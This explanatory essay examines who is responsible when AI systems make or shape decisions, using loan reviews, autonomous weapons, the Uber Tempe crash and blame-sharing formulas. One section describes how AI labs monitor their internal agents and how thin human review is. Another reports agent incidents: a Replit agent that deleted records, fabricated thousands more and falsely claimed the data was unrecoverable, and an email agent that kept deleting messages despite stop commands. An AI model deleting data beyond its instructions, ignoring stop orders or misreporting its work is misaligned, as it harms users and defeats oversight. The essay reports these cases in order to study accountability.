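Article 28 is more lenient towards civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The difference would matter if we judged the bank's manager by analogy. By the military standard, he should have known that the system underrated people with short credit histories, because the warning was in the manual on his shelf. The civilian standard might excuse him, because he can hardly have consciously disregarded a warning he never read. The military standard seems better suited to someone who puts a system in charge of 60,000 applications a year, at least when the question is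 blame rather than criminal punishment.

Schieman argues that command responsibility and the ordinary moral idea of shared responsibility are together enough to answer Sparrow's claim that nobody could be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Schieman adds that no soldier has ever acted autonomously if that means acting only for one's own ends, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community, and their commanders share responsibility for how they fight.

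One of Schieman's cases is the American soldier Steven Green. In Iraq, Green and three other soldiers raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had enlisted him despite several criminal convictions by granting him a "moral waiver". On a mental health screening form, he listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis". Before the murders, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill, but his superiors left him in the field.

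Green is to blame for the murders. Schieman thinks Green's superiors are also to blame, more or less independently of him, because they let him go on soldiering despite overwhelming evidence that he could not be trusted to kill only those he was permitted to. If that is right, superiors are still to blame when the killer is a machine that nobody can blame. A commander who sends out a weapon despite clear evidence that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians has made the same kind of mistake as Green's superiors.

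This is convincing as a moral argument, but the law is harder to apply to machines. Under Article 28, a commander answers for a crime that someone else committed. International crimes generally require intent and knowledge, which a machine does not have in the legal sense. So if an autonomous weapon kills prisoners, its commander may have no subordinate who committed a crime. A prosecutor would then have to show that the commander committed one herself. Carelessness is usually not enough, so the prosecutor might have to show, for example, that she launched the weapon knowing it would kill them.

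Suppose two commanders ignore equally clear warnings. One sends out soldiers who murder prisoners, and the other sends out a machine that kills the same number of prisoners. The first can be guilty because she should have known what her soldiers would do. Oddly, the second may be guilty of nothing under the Statute, although she was just as careless.

The duty to punish also has no real equivalent for machines. A commander can have a soldier arrested and tried, and soldiers who expect this have a reason to behave. She can withdraw a machine or have engineers correct it, but she cannot deter it. Her control therefore has to come from the limits she sets and her ability to switch it off. Schieman regards autonomous weapons as sophisticated tools and thinks responsibility for using them works roughly as it does for existing "smart" weapons. This view fits the instrument account better than it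 fits the picture of a commander and her subordinates. Schieman also thinks these weapons will demand more foresight and competence than earlier ones, and that many people may share the blame for what the weapons do.

Filler offers another military model, which does not depend on anyone having committed a crime. Under US Navy regulations, a captain is responsible for her ship even when she is not on the bridge. If the crew negligently causes a collision while she is asleep, the navy relieves her of command. Filler says that leaders lose their posts for failing to build organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision, not for every failure. This model suits the bank better than Article 28 does. The manager could lose his authority over lending for running the system badly, even if no one proved that he did something wrong on the day it refused the van buyer.

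Filler argues that a person can delegate the execution of a task without delegating responsibility for it. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics similarly lets people cede control in limited contexts but not ultimate responsibility. When a system acts too fast for anyone to interrupt it, the commander has to put her judgement into the rules and constraints she gives it beforehand. Filler's main worry is that leaders will use the machine as a "moral car wash", experiencing violence as something the technology authorised and not as their own decision. Confidence scores make it easier to avoid feeling responsible in this way. The same can happen on a smaller scale in a bank, when a manager sees that the system was 94 per cent confident in a refusal and no longer feels that he refused anybody.

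Filler concludes that any gap in accountability results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. That is too sweeping for arrangements that grew out of many small changes, but it is a good starting presumption because it requires the organisation to show that it took care.

### How far people have stepped back

Some of the most detailed figures on how far people have stepped back come from companies that use AI to develop AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does.

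Anthropic measured Claude's role in its work using a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March.

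At level 4, a person sets the task, lets the system go first and supervises, which resembles leading from behind. The scale measures how much Claude does, not how well anyone supervises it, so a researcher who studies every result and one who glances at a summary could both have their work counted at level 4. Anthropic based its ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk.

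Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors its agents, about 30,000 of which were working at any one time on its main internal platform. Software screens each action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system examines the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week, of which people review about 50. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the flagged records come from 50 to 100 million a week, so people review at most about one in a million.

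That figure understates human oversight because it counts only the people who review records for safety. The researchers who set the agents' tasks also see the results. But a researcher who wants working code may not notice that the agent obtained it in a way it should not have, which is what the safety reviewers look for.

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean AI companies delegating their research to AI agents, and they divide it into three parts. The companies have come close to handing over the work itself. At Anthropic, for example, Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that is merged. The companies have also handed over most of the checking. They have handed over decision-making the least, and people still set the general direction and approve important steps such as releasing a model.

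The summary of the same paper makes the stronger claim that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and decisions to release models. The 26 per cent figure does not establish this, because it covers research tasks whose results a person is supposed to approve. Pistillo and colleagues have better evidence that the change may be coming. In one Anthropic project, for example, AI agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

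The companies also have a strong reason to keep stepping back. Anthropic reports that Claude spends around 80 per cent of its working sessions waiting for a person to respond. Once AI does most of a job quickly, the remaining human steps take up most of the time, so removing one saves more than making the AI faster. At the bank, if the system takes a second to score an application and the reviewer takes two minutes to confirm it, doubling the system's speed saves only half a second.

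METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers were still in control in the autumn of 2026 and that much of the speedup came from using AI as a research assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers move faster.

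People at these companies thus still set the goals, while software does most of the monitoring. That could be a responsible way to lead from behind if somebody had measured how often the software and the people who review its flags miss something. Apollo has tested monitoring software from both Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures for it to find. Pistillo and colleagues know of no such published test for the human reviewers. They also point out that the reviewers could easily fall behind. Reviewers handling 50 cases a week would need almost two years to clear 5,000 flags from a single incident, although a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

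Pistillo and colleagues want each company to say which decisions it will never delegate, such as approving a large training run or shutting down its agents. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions, but not which ones. Pistillo and colleagues want to reserve decisions for safety reasons, since an AI system with the wrong goals could do great damage if it could approve its own successor. Some decisions may also be worth reserving for humans even if an AI system would get them right.

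### Decisions that should not be handed over

The philosopher Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that something can be missing even when a system's decision is correct and somebody is accountable for it. The argument concerns people who already have duties to those they decide about, such as judges, doctors and fellow citizens. Someone facing life in prison, or losing insurance cover for a treatment that would save her life, deserves to have the decision made and communicated by a person who appreciates what it means for her in particular. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight".

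The argument relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person. Unlike admiration, it doesn't have to be earned. A judge who sentences a man to life in prison without considering what that means for him has failed to respect him, even if the sentence is right. Susienka thinks that handing the decision to an AI system fails him in the same way, because nobody has considered the decision at all. She adds that handing over such decisions also harms the people who do it, because they lose practice in moral judgement and some of their responsibility for their society. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should discuss which ones.

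Leading from behind cannot satisfy this right. A court official could choose a sentencing system carefully, set its limits, watch it, correct it and answer every complaint, and still never have thought about a particular defendant before the system sentenced him. The official is responsible for the sentences as a group, but Susienka wants someone to bear the weight of each one. The decisions she discusses are also rarely as urgent as those in war or on the road, so speed is a poor reason to hand them over.

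One objection to insisting on human judges is that they may make more mistakes than a system would. Suppose judges wrongly impose a life sentence in three cases out of 100, and a system would do so in one. With human judges, two more people in every 100 would then be wrongly imprisoned for life. Many defendants would accept being treated with much less respect to reduce that risk.

Susienka answers in part that accuracy is not a neutral standard, because somebody has to decide which mistakes are acceptable. Her example is a credit system designed to protect the bank, which turns away some people who would have been low risks. This is a fair warning, and it describes the 20 per cent line well. But it does not defeat the objection when everyone agrees what a mistake is, as with imprisoning an innocent person for life. Perhaps people should be able to waive the right, so that a defendant who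 trusts the system more than the judge can choose the system.

A judge could also decide the case herself and use the system only to check for errors. Susienka is wary of relying on this arrangement. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, was supposed to be one consideration among several, but she says courts have often used it alone. A right to a human decision would therefore have to include enough time and information for the person to decide. The bank's original arrangement formally gave every applicant a human decision, but the reviewer had only two minutes for each file, which was too little time to decide properly.

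It is less clear whether the van buyer has such a right. She lost a deposit rather than her freedom, and a bank owes its customers less than a doctor owes her patients. She would probably be content with a well-run system and a manager who reopened her application when she called. If the bank were deciding whether to repossess her home, she would have a much stronger claim to have someone read her file and tell her the decision in person.

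## Whether the person who signs off is really in control

Having a person read the file helps an applicant only if that person can recognise and reverse a bad recommendation. Most arguments for holding supervisors responsible assume that supervisors can do both. Nyholm holds a driver responsible for the car she supervises, and a manager who leads from behind relies on somebody noticing when to step in. The bank's reviewer has the authority to reverse any recommendation. But if people in her position usually cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, that authority gives her little control, and it would be unfair to blame her for the system's mistakes.

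Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people usually cannot oversee government algorithms effectively. He examined 41 documents that call for such oversight, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and those who discussed the evidence mostly expressed doubts.

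### Why people accept bad advice

Green describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a system. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the system gave no warning, as when the reviewer misses a forged payslip that the software did not flag. In an error of commission, a person follows advice that the evidence contradicts, as when the reviewer has the van buyer's three years of invoices open and still confirms the refusal. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

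A closely related problem is complacency, in which people watch an automated system less closely than they should. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research that has found complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so making a system more reliable tends to make its supervisor less attentive.

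Expertise does not fully protect people from an AI system's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. It also describes an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which participants read the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. In his summary of such research, however, Green says that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people are usually wrong about when to depart from it.

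The policies Green examined do little about any of this. The weakest restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, so an agency can avoid them by having someone click "approve". Others rely on officials to overrule the algorithm when necessary, but officials often make decisions worse when they overrule it. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently rejected algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

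The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight without defining the term. Several recommend explanations to help the person understand the system, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Baum and colleagues want systems to give reasons, which could have the same effect, although the experiments may not have tested the kind of explanation they propose.

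Green's second objection is that oversight policies make bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The judge's discretion reassured the court, but it didn't solve either of the problems Green raises. Green argues that a score is useless if judges may use it only when they would have reached the same decision anyway, and that a score can improve sentencing only by influencing it.

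He wants institutions to do the checking instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the justification. Similarly, a manager at the bank would have to show that two minutes was long enough before setting that target.

The second objection holds even if human review works in some places. A policy that doesn't require anyone to check whether review works will approve it both where it works and where it fails.

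### When review works better

Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from studies of people who had little reason to try. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers, who try to get through as many tasks as they can, questions they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing work like their own. When experts doing familiar work did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

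The bank's reviewer falls between these groups. She knows about lending, but like the online workers, she has a reason to hurry, because her target is 240 files a day.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what makes people better or worse at checking an AI system's work. Each of their 2,784 participants, all living in the United States, reviewed ten carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers controlled which figures were wrong. They randomly varied whether the first three were all right or all wrong, whether anyone who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

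Participants who had to supply corrections engaged less and were more likely to accept wrong figures. The bonus made no consistent difference. Participants' attitude to AI, measured a week earlier, was the best predictor of performance. Sceptics caught errors more reliably than people who liked automation.

So if the bank's form lets the reviewer confirm a recommendation with one click but makes her write a paragraph to reverse it, she will probably let more errors through. The manager is responsible for that form. The bonus result also casts some doubt on the survey's suggestion that people accept bad advice because they have no incentive to check it, but a bonus for an online task is a much weaker motive than a professional's concern for her clients.

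In other settings, AI has improved human review. When someone does not respond to a lawsuit over a debt, a court may rule for the creditor by default, but somebody should first check that the creditor's papers meet the requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that cites the documents behind its answers. With it, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88 to 94 per cent, and they spent over a quarter less time on each requirement. They made 48 per cent fewer errors about the debtor's address and 62 per cent fewer about the balance owed.

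A reviewer can look up an address in the document that the assistant cites, but an applicant's chance of default isn't written anywhere in the file. The survey's findings are consistent with this difference, since most of the studies that found automation bias had asked people to make predictions.

### Twelve errors in 240 files

Suppose the loan system's recommendation is wrong in 12 of the day's 240 cases. Six are the wrong refusals already counted, and the other six are loans it should not have recommended. The reviewer reverses 12 recommendations, but only four of those are wrong.

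| | Recommendation wrong | Recommendation sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She confirms it | 8 | 220 | 228 |
| She reverses it | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | 228 | 240 |

The day ends with 16 wrong decisions, eight that she missed and eight that she introduced. If the bank had sent out the system's recommendations unreviewed, there would have been 12.

She corrects 33 per cent of the wrong recommendations and reverses 3.5 per cent of the sound ones. Because there are 19 sound recommendations for every wrong one, her review reduces errors only if the first rate is more than 19 times the second. It is about nine and a half times, so her review adds errors. If the developer cut the system's errors to three a day, the required ratio would rise to 79. As the system improves, she therefore has to be better at telling wrong recommendations from sound ones, while complacency is likely to make her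 less attentive.

Suppose she would make 30 errors a day without the system. An experiment that compared her work with and without it, as the one on debt cases did, would show that the system helped, because her errors fell from 30 to 16. That would be true even though the system makes fewer errors without her.

Some errors are also worse than others. Suppose her four corrections all stopped loans that would have defaulted, and in all eight of her bad reversals she refused people who would have repaid. If each default costs the bank £4,000 and each repaid loan earns it £1,000, she saves the bank £16,000 and loses it £8,000. The bank is £8,000 better off, but eight people don't get loans they should have had.

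Planners should measure how often reviewers correct errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on American food assistance payments. It assumes that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors AI flags, and also tests rates of 60 and 100 per cent. The loan reviewer corrects 33 per cent of errors, but nobody tells her which files to suspect.

The van buyer's refusal is one of the eight errors the reviewer missed. How much the van buyer can blame the reviewer depends on what she could have seen in two minutes. The reviewer is at fault if the invoices were on the first page and she did not look, but the fault is mostly the manager's if they were in an attachment that takes five minutes to read.

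She is more fully responsible for the eight errors she introduced, because the system had got those cases right. An applicant she refused because she distrusts the self-employed has a stronger complaint against her than the van buyer does. If she read the file carefully and still misjudged it, she may not deserve blame, since anyone who predicts whether people will repay will sometimes be wrong.

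She does not deserve blame for the overall result, at least until someone shows her the figures. She sees one file at a time and never learns how most of them turn out, so she cannot know that two out of three of her reversals are wrong. The bank can find out much more by testing her. Once it knows that her review adds four errors a day, or 1,000 in a working year, it is responsible for them if it changes nothing.

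### The safety driver in Tempe

If the bank never finds out, the reviewer may take the blame for the system's mistakes as well as her own. She would then be a "moral crumple zone", as Smith and colleagues fear doctors will become. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) introduced the term in *Moral Crumple Zones*, by analogy with the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash. Here the technology is protected at the expense of the nearest operator, who had only limited control over it.

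One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the reading they relied on was misleading. The plant's managers had also ignored a recurring blockage that helped start the accident.

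Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The story also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

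The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, which Parks discusses, is a harder case. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the test car when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
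| 3.9 | Tracks Herzberg without predicting her path | Is looking down as the car leaves a bend, where an attentive driver could see Herzberg |
| 1.2 | Judges a collision imminent and holds back braking for one second | Is looking down |
| About 1 | Is still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Has not made an emergency stop | Begins to steer away |

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on another phone.

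Uber had made her attention almost the only protection. Its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although its operators had encountered some and were trained to expect them. Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it ignored her previous positions. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Tests suggest that this braking would have prevented the collision or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

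The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign blame, but the criminal cases also put Vasquez's responsibility ahead of Uber's. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, as WAMC (2019) reported. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Meyer (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

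Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to naming Vasquez as the probable cause. He thinks a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine completions of the test route, and that the phrase "automation complacency" wrongly attributes the fault to the driver's mind. This would be a strong defence of a driver whose mind had wandered, but it is weaker for Vasquez, who started a television show before setting off. Like the driver who knows he has epilepsy, she had control at the beginning of the trip, when she could have put the phone away.

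She could have prevented the death and is partly to blame for it, so she was not simply a crumple zone. But the NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency, so Uber could have planned for it. When Uber resumed testing, it put two operators in each car, left the Volvo's braking on and installed cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away. It could have done all this before the crash, so it cannot claim to have done its best. The case fits Elish's account mainly because the person with the fewest ways to make the car safer was the only one to face criminal charges.

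### Meaningful human control

Vasquez had a steering wheel and a brake, which is control in the plainest sense. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that responsibility requires more than this. They were developing the idea of "meaningful human control", which came from debates about autonomous weapons. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* both restate their two conditions:

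1. Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people concerned.
2. Tracing: it is possible to trace the behaviour to at least one person who understood the system, could influence it and accepts responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. If a loan system must get an officer's agreement before refusing anyone with a short credit history, it responds to a good reason for caution even when nobody is watching it. A reviewer who confirms every decision adds nothing to tracking, because the decisions would be the same without her.

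The bank meets neither condition. Three years of steady invoices are a good reason to lend to the van buyer, but the system gives them too little weight. As for tracing, the reviewer can reverse a refusal but may not know about the 20 per cent line. The developer understands the line but never sees the applicants. The manager could have learned enough to connect the line to the applicants, but he filed the manual without reading it.

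The tracing condition needs careful wording, or the manager could stay out of the chain of responsibility by remaining ignorant of how the system works. It should require the bank, before using the system, to put someone in place who understands it.

Tracking also leaves open whose reasons count, the bank's or the applicant's, and an engineer cannot settle that by improving the software.

Methnani and colleagues propose "variable autonomy" as a way to design for both conditions. Such a system can move between full autonomy and complete human control, and its user can take over some parts while leaving others to the machine. Its designers have to work out in advance which parts a person might take over, in what circumstances, and whether she will know enough to do it well.

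Suppose a large factory closes, and the reviewer realises that the system still treats wages there as secure. She could take over every application from that town for a month and leave the rest to the system. If there are 20 such applications a day, she has 24 minutes for each. Her judgement is also likely to add something, because she can take account of the closure, which the system has missed.

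The same design is riskier in a car. Elish notes that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, and that Google changed its approach to self-driving cars because it could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem". A loan decision can wait until the next morning, but the reviewer will rarely use the switch if she still has to clear 240 files. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that she will use it less if it makes more work for her.

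### Approving steps and authorising a result

AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps, so a person can approve every step without agreeing to the result. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) discusses several incidents from 2025 and 2026. In one, an investor named Lemkin used a Replit coding agent to build software on a database of contacts. He set limits and wrote the key ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives and made up 4,000 others. It also falsely told him that he could not recover the data.

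In another incident, Yue, a researcher at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent's memory system lost the instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but it carried on until she shut down the process by hand.

Huang argues that oversight often happens at the wrong level. People say what they want in ordinary language, and software prompts them to approve individual operations, but the harm comes from the operations' combined effect. A log could record 47 approvals and still not show that anyone had agreed to the outcome. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but Huang points out that it does not specify which level the oversight must cover.

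The bank could easily run into this problem. Suppose a new agent asks the reviewer to approve three steps: request a year of payslips, send a reminder after three days, and close the application if none arrive within a week. Each step seems reasonable, but self-employed people have no payslips, so the agent closes all their applications. The reviewer approved every step without ever deciding to stop lending to the self-employed. She is to blame only if she should have foreseen this result, and it is harder to foresee if the steps reach her on different days among hundreds of other requests.

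The deletions are slightly different because Lemkin and Yue had tried to prevent them. But they set their limits through instructions in a conversation, which an agent can lose or disregard. If Yue had given the agent access to read her messages but not delete them, losing the instruction would have done no harm. She was also watching and tried to intervene, which Vasquez did not do until it was too late. One could reproach Yue for giving the agent so much access, but not for failing to supervise it. Whoever designed the stop command, which did not stop the agent, bears more responsibility than she does.

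Engineers at Amazon also had less choice about using the tool. Huang reports that the company told them to use its AI coding tool for at least 80 per cent of their weekly work. Weeks later, the tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The engineers had authorised it to help with coding, but nobody had authorised it to decide that this was the right repair. A company that sets such a target takes on some of the responsibility that an engineer would bear if they had chosen the tool freely.

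Huang proposes that people approve the intended result before the agent starts. Drawing on a Google DeepMind proposal, Huang argues that anyone who cannot formally specify the expected outcome has given the agent a licence rather than a task. By this strict test the bank could delegate very little, since nobody can write a complete formal definition of fair lending. But it could still specify part of the outcome, for example by making the agent pause if the share of self-employed applicants it turns away doubles within a week. That rule would have exposed the problem with the payslips.

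### Testing a reviewer's control

A reviewer's job title and signature are poor evidence that she controls the decision. A better test is to change the system's recommendation and see whether her decision changes with it. The bank could prepare pairs of matching files, one marked "grant" and the other "refuse", and mix them into her work weeks apart. If she confirms both recommendations, the system is making the decision. She is making it if she decides both files the same way, though this does not show that she decides well.

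To find out how well she decides, the bank needs to know how many wrong recommendations she corrects and how many sound ones she reverses. It also needs enough cases. If she corrects four errors out of 12 in a day, a 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with that result, runs from about 10 to 65 per cent. She might miss nearly all the errors or catch most of them, so one bad day is mostly chance and a poor reason to discipline her. If she corrects 100 errors out of 300 over 25 working days, the range narrows to between 28 and 39 per cent.

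The bank should also check what happens after she reverses a recommendation. Her authority is mainly formal if a supervisor usually restores the system's decision, if the refusal letter has already gone out, or if she misses her target whenever she reverses more than a few recommendations.

These averages can't show whether she is to blame for one particular refusal. To find out, the bank could give the van buyer's file to ten other competent reviewers, with the same screen and the same two minutes. If nine reverse the refusal, the van buyer has good reason to blame the reviewer who originally confirmed it. If only one does, the bank should repeat the test with sixteen minutes each. If nine then reverse it, the van buyer's complaint is against the manager who set the two-minute limit.

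## How the shares of responsibility could be calculated

The van buyer will often have a fair complaint against both the reviewer, who should have looked harder, and the manager, who should have given the reviewer more time. People readily put figures on such cases, such as "seventy-thirty". But it isn't obvious that responsibility has a total that can be divided, as a restaurant bill does. Kiener thinks thirty people can each be answerable for the whole of a harm. Smith and colleagues wanted doctors and developers to agree on criteria instead of fixed percentages.

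Several computer scientists and engineers have nevertheless proposed formulas. These disagree even about very simple cases, because they measure different things.

### How close an act came to deciding the outcome

A vote can help a candidate win even if it wasn't decisive. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern therefore base a voter's degree of responsibility on k, the smallest number of other things that would have to change before her vote became decisive. Her degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if her vote was not a cause at all. If a candidate wins by six votes to five, each supporter's vote is decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If he wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/6.

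If a vote passes 6–5, any one supporter could change the result by switching sides, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. At 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one voter's switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. At 1,001–0, k is 500 and each voter scores 1/501.

The bank's refusal of the van buyer's loan needed both the system's recommendation and the reviewer's confirmation. Changing either would have got the buyer the loan, so the system and the reviewer each score 1. Suppose instead that the bank refuses anyone whom either the system or the reviewer rejects, and that the reviewer decides before seeing the recommendation. Both reject the van buyer. The reviewer's rejection would have been decisive only if the system had accepted the application. That is one change, so the reviewer scores 1/2, and the system scores 1/2 for the same reason.

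These scores can total more than 1, so they are not percentages of a whole. The eleven voters' scores total 11/6, and the system's and the reviewer's scores total 2 when the refusal requires both.

Under this measure, adding a second reviewer reduces the first reviewer's credit for catching an error but not their responsibility for missing one. Suppose two reviewers read every file. If both catch a wrong refusal, each scores only 1/2 for catching it, because the other would have caught it alone. If both miss it, each scores 1 for the failure, because either could have stopped it.

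The scores also depend on the description of the case. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock reaches it first. If the description leaves out the timing, each throw scores 1/2. If it includes the timing, Billy's throw is not a cause and scores 0. Suzy's then scores 1 or 1/2, depending on whether we may imagine Billy missing, although he never misses. In a real accident, people would probably argue much more about the description than about the arithmetic.

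People's ordinary judgements seem to follow a similar pattern. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes research in which Gerstenberg and Lagnado used a triangle-counting game to study how people assign responsibility to members of a group. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the participants' judgements better than a measure based on whether each player had made the difference, or one based on how far off each player's count was.

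### Shares that add up to a whole

Scores that add up to 2 are little use for dividing a fixed sum, such as the cost of compensating the van buyer. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always add up to the total being divided. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that they were originally a way to share a surplus that several producers had created together.

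Imagine the parties joining one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, we note how much the outcome changes when a given party joins. That party's share is the average of these changes. *MACIE* (2025), which uses the method to explain the behaviour of groups of AI agents, gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

share of i = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ Y(S with i) − Y(S) ]

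Here n is the number of parties, S is any set of parties that excludes party i, |S| is the number of parties in S, and Y(S) is the outcome when only the parties in S are active. The fraction is the proportion of the possible orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Two parties can join in only two orders. Let the outcome be 1 if the bank wrongly refuses the van buyer and 0 otherwise. If the refusal requires both the system and the reviewer, the second to join adds 1 and the first adds nothing, so each averages 1/2 across the two orders. If either is enough, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each again averages 1/2.

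| Case | Chockler and Halpern's score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal needs both system and reviewer | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Either is enough for refusal | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| 6–5 vote | 1 for each supporter | 1/6 for each supporter |
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 each | 1/11 each |

The Shapley value therefore does not show a difference that matters to the van buyer. The reviewer alone could have saved the buyer's loan if a refusal required both the reviewer and the AI system, but not if either one was enough.

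Suppose the reviewer did not look for the invoices, but they were in an attachment that she could not have read anyway in the two minutes the manager allowed. The wrong refusal then requires the system's mistake and at least one of two other factors, the reviewer's carelessness or the manager's time limit. The three parties' contributions can be added one at a time in six orders. The system's contribution completes the set needed for the refusal in four of those orders, and the reviewer's and the manager's each complete it in one. The shares are therefore 2/3 for the system and 1/6 each for the reviewer and the manager. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the system scores 1 and the other two score 1/2 each.

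The ranking is believable, because the system's mistake was necessary for the outcome, while either of the human failings would have been enough to let it through. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* claims only that such values can rank events by how much they mattered causally, and that a particular value may have no meaning of its own. The system's share of 2/3 is harder to use, because software cannot pay two thirds of a deposit and the formula does not divide that share between the developer that built the system and the bank that chose it.

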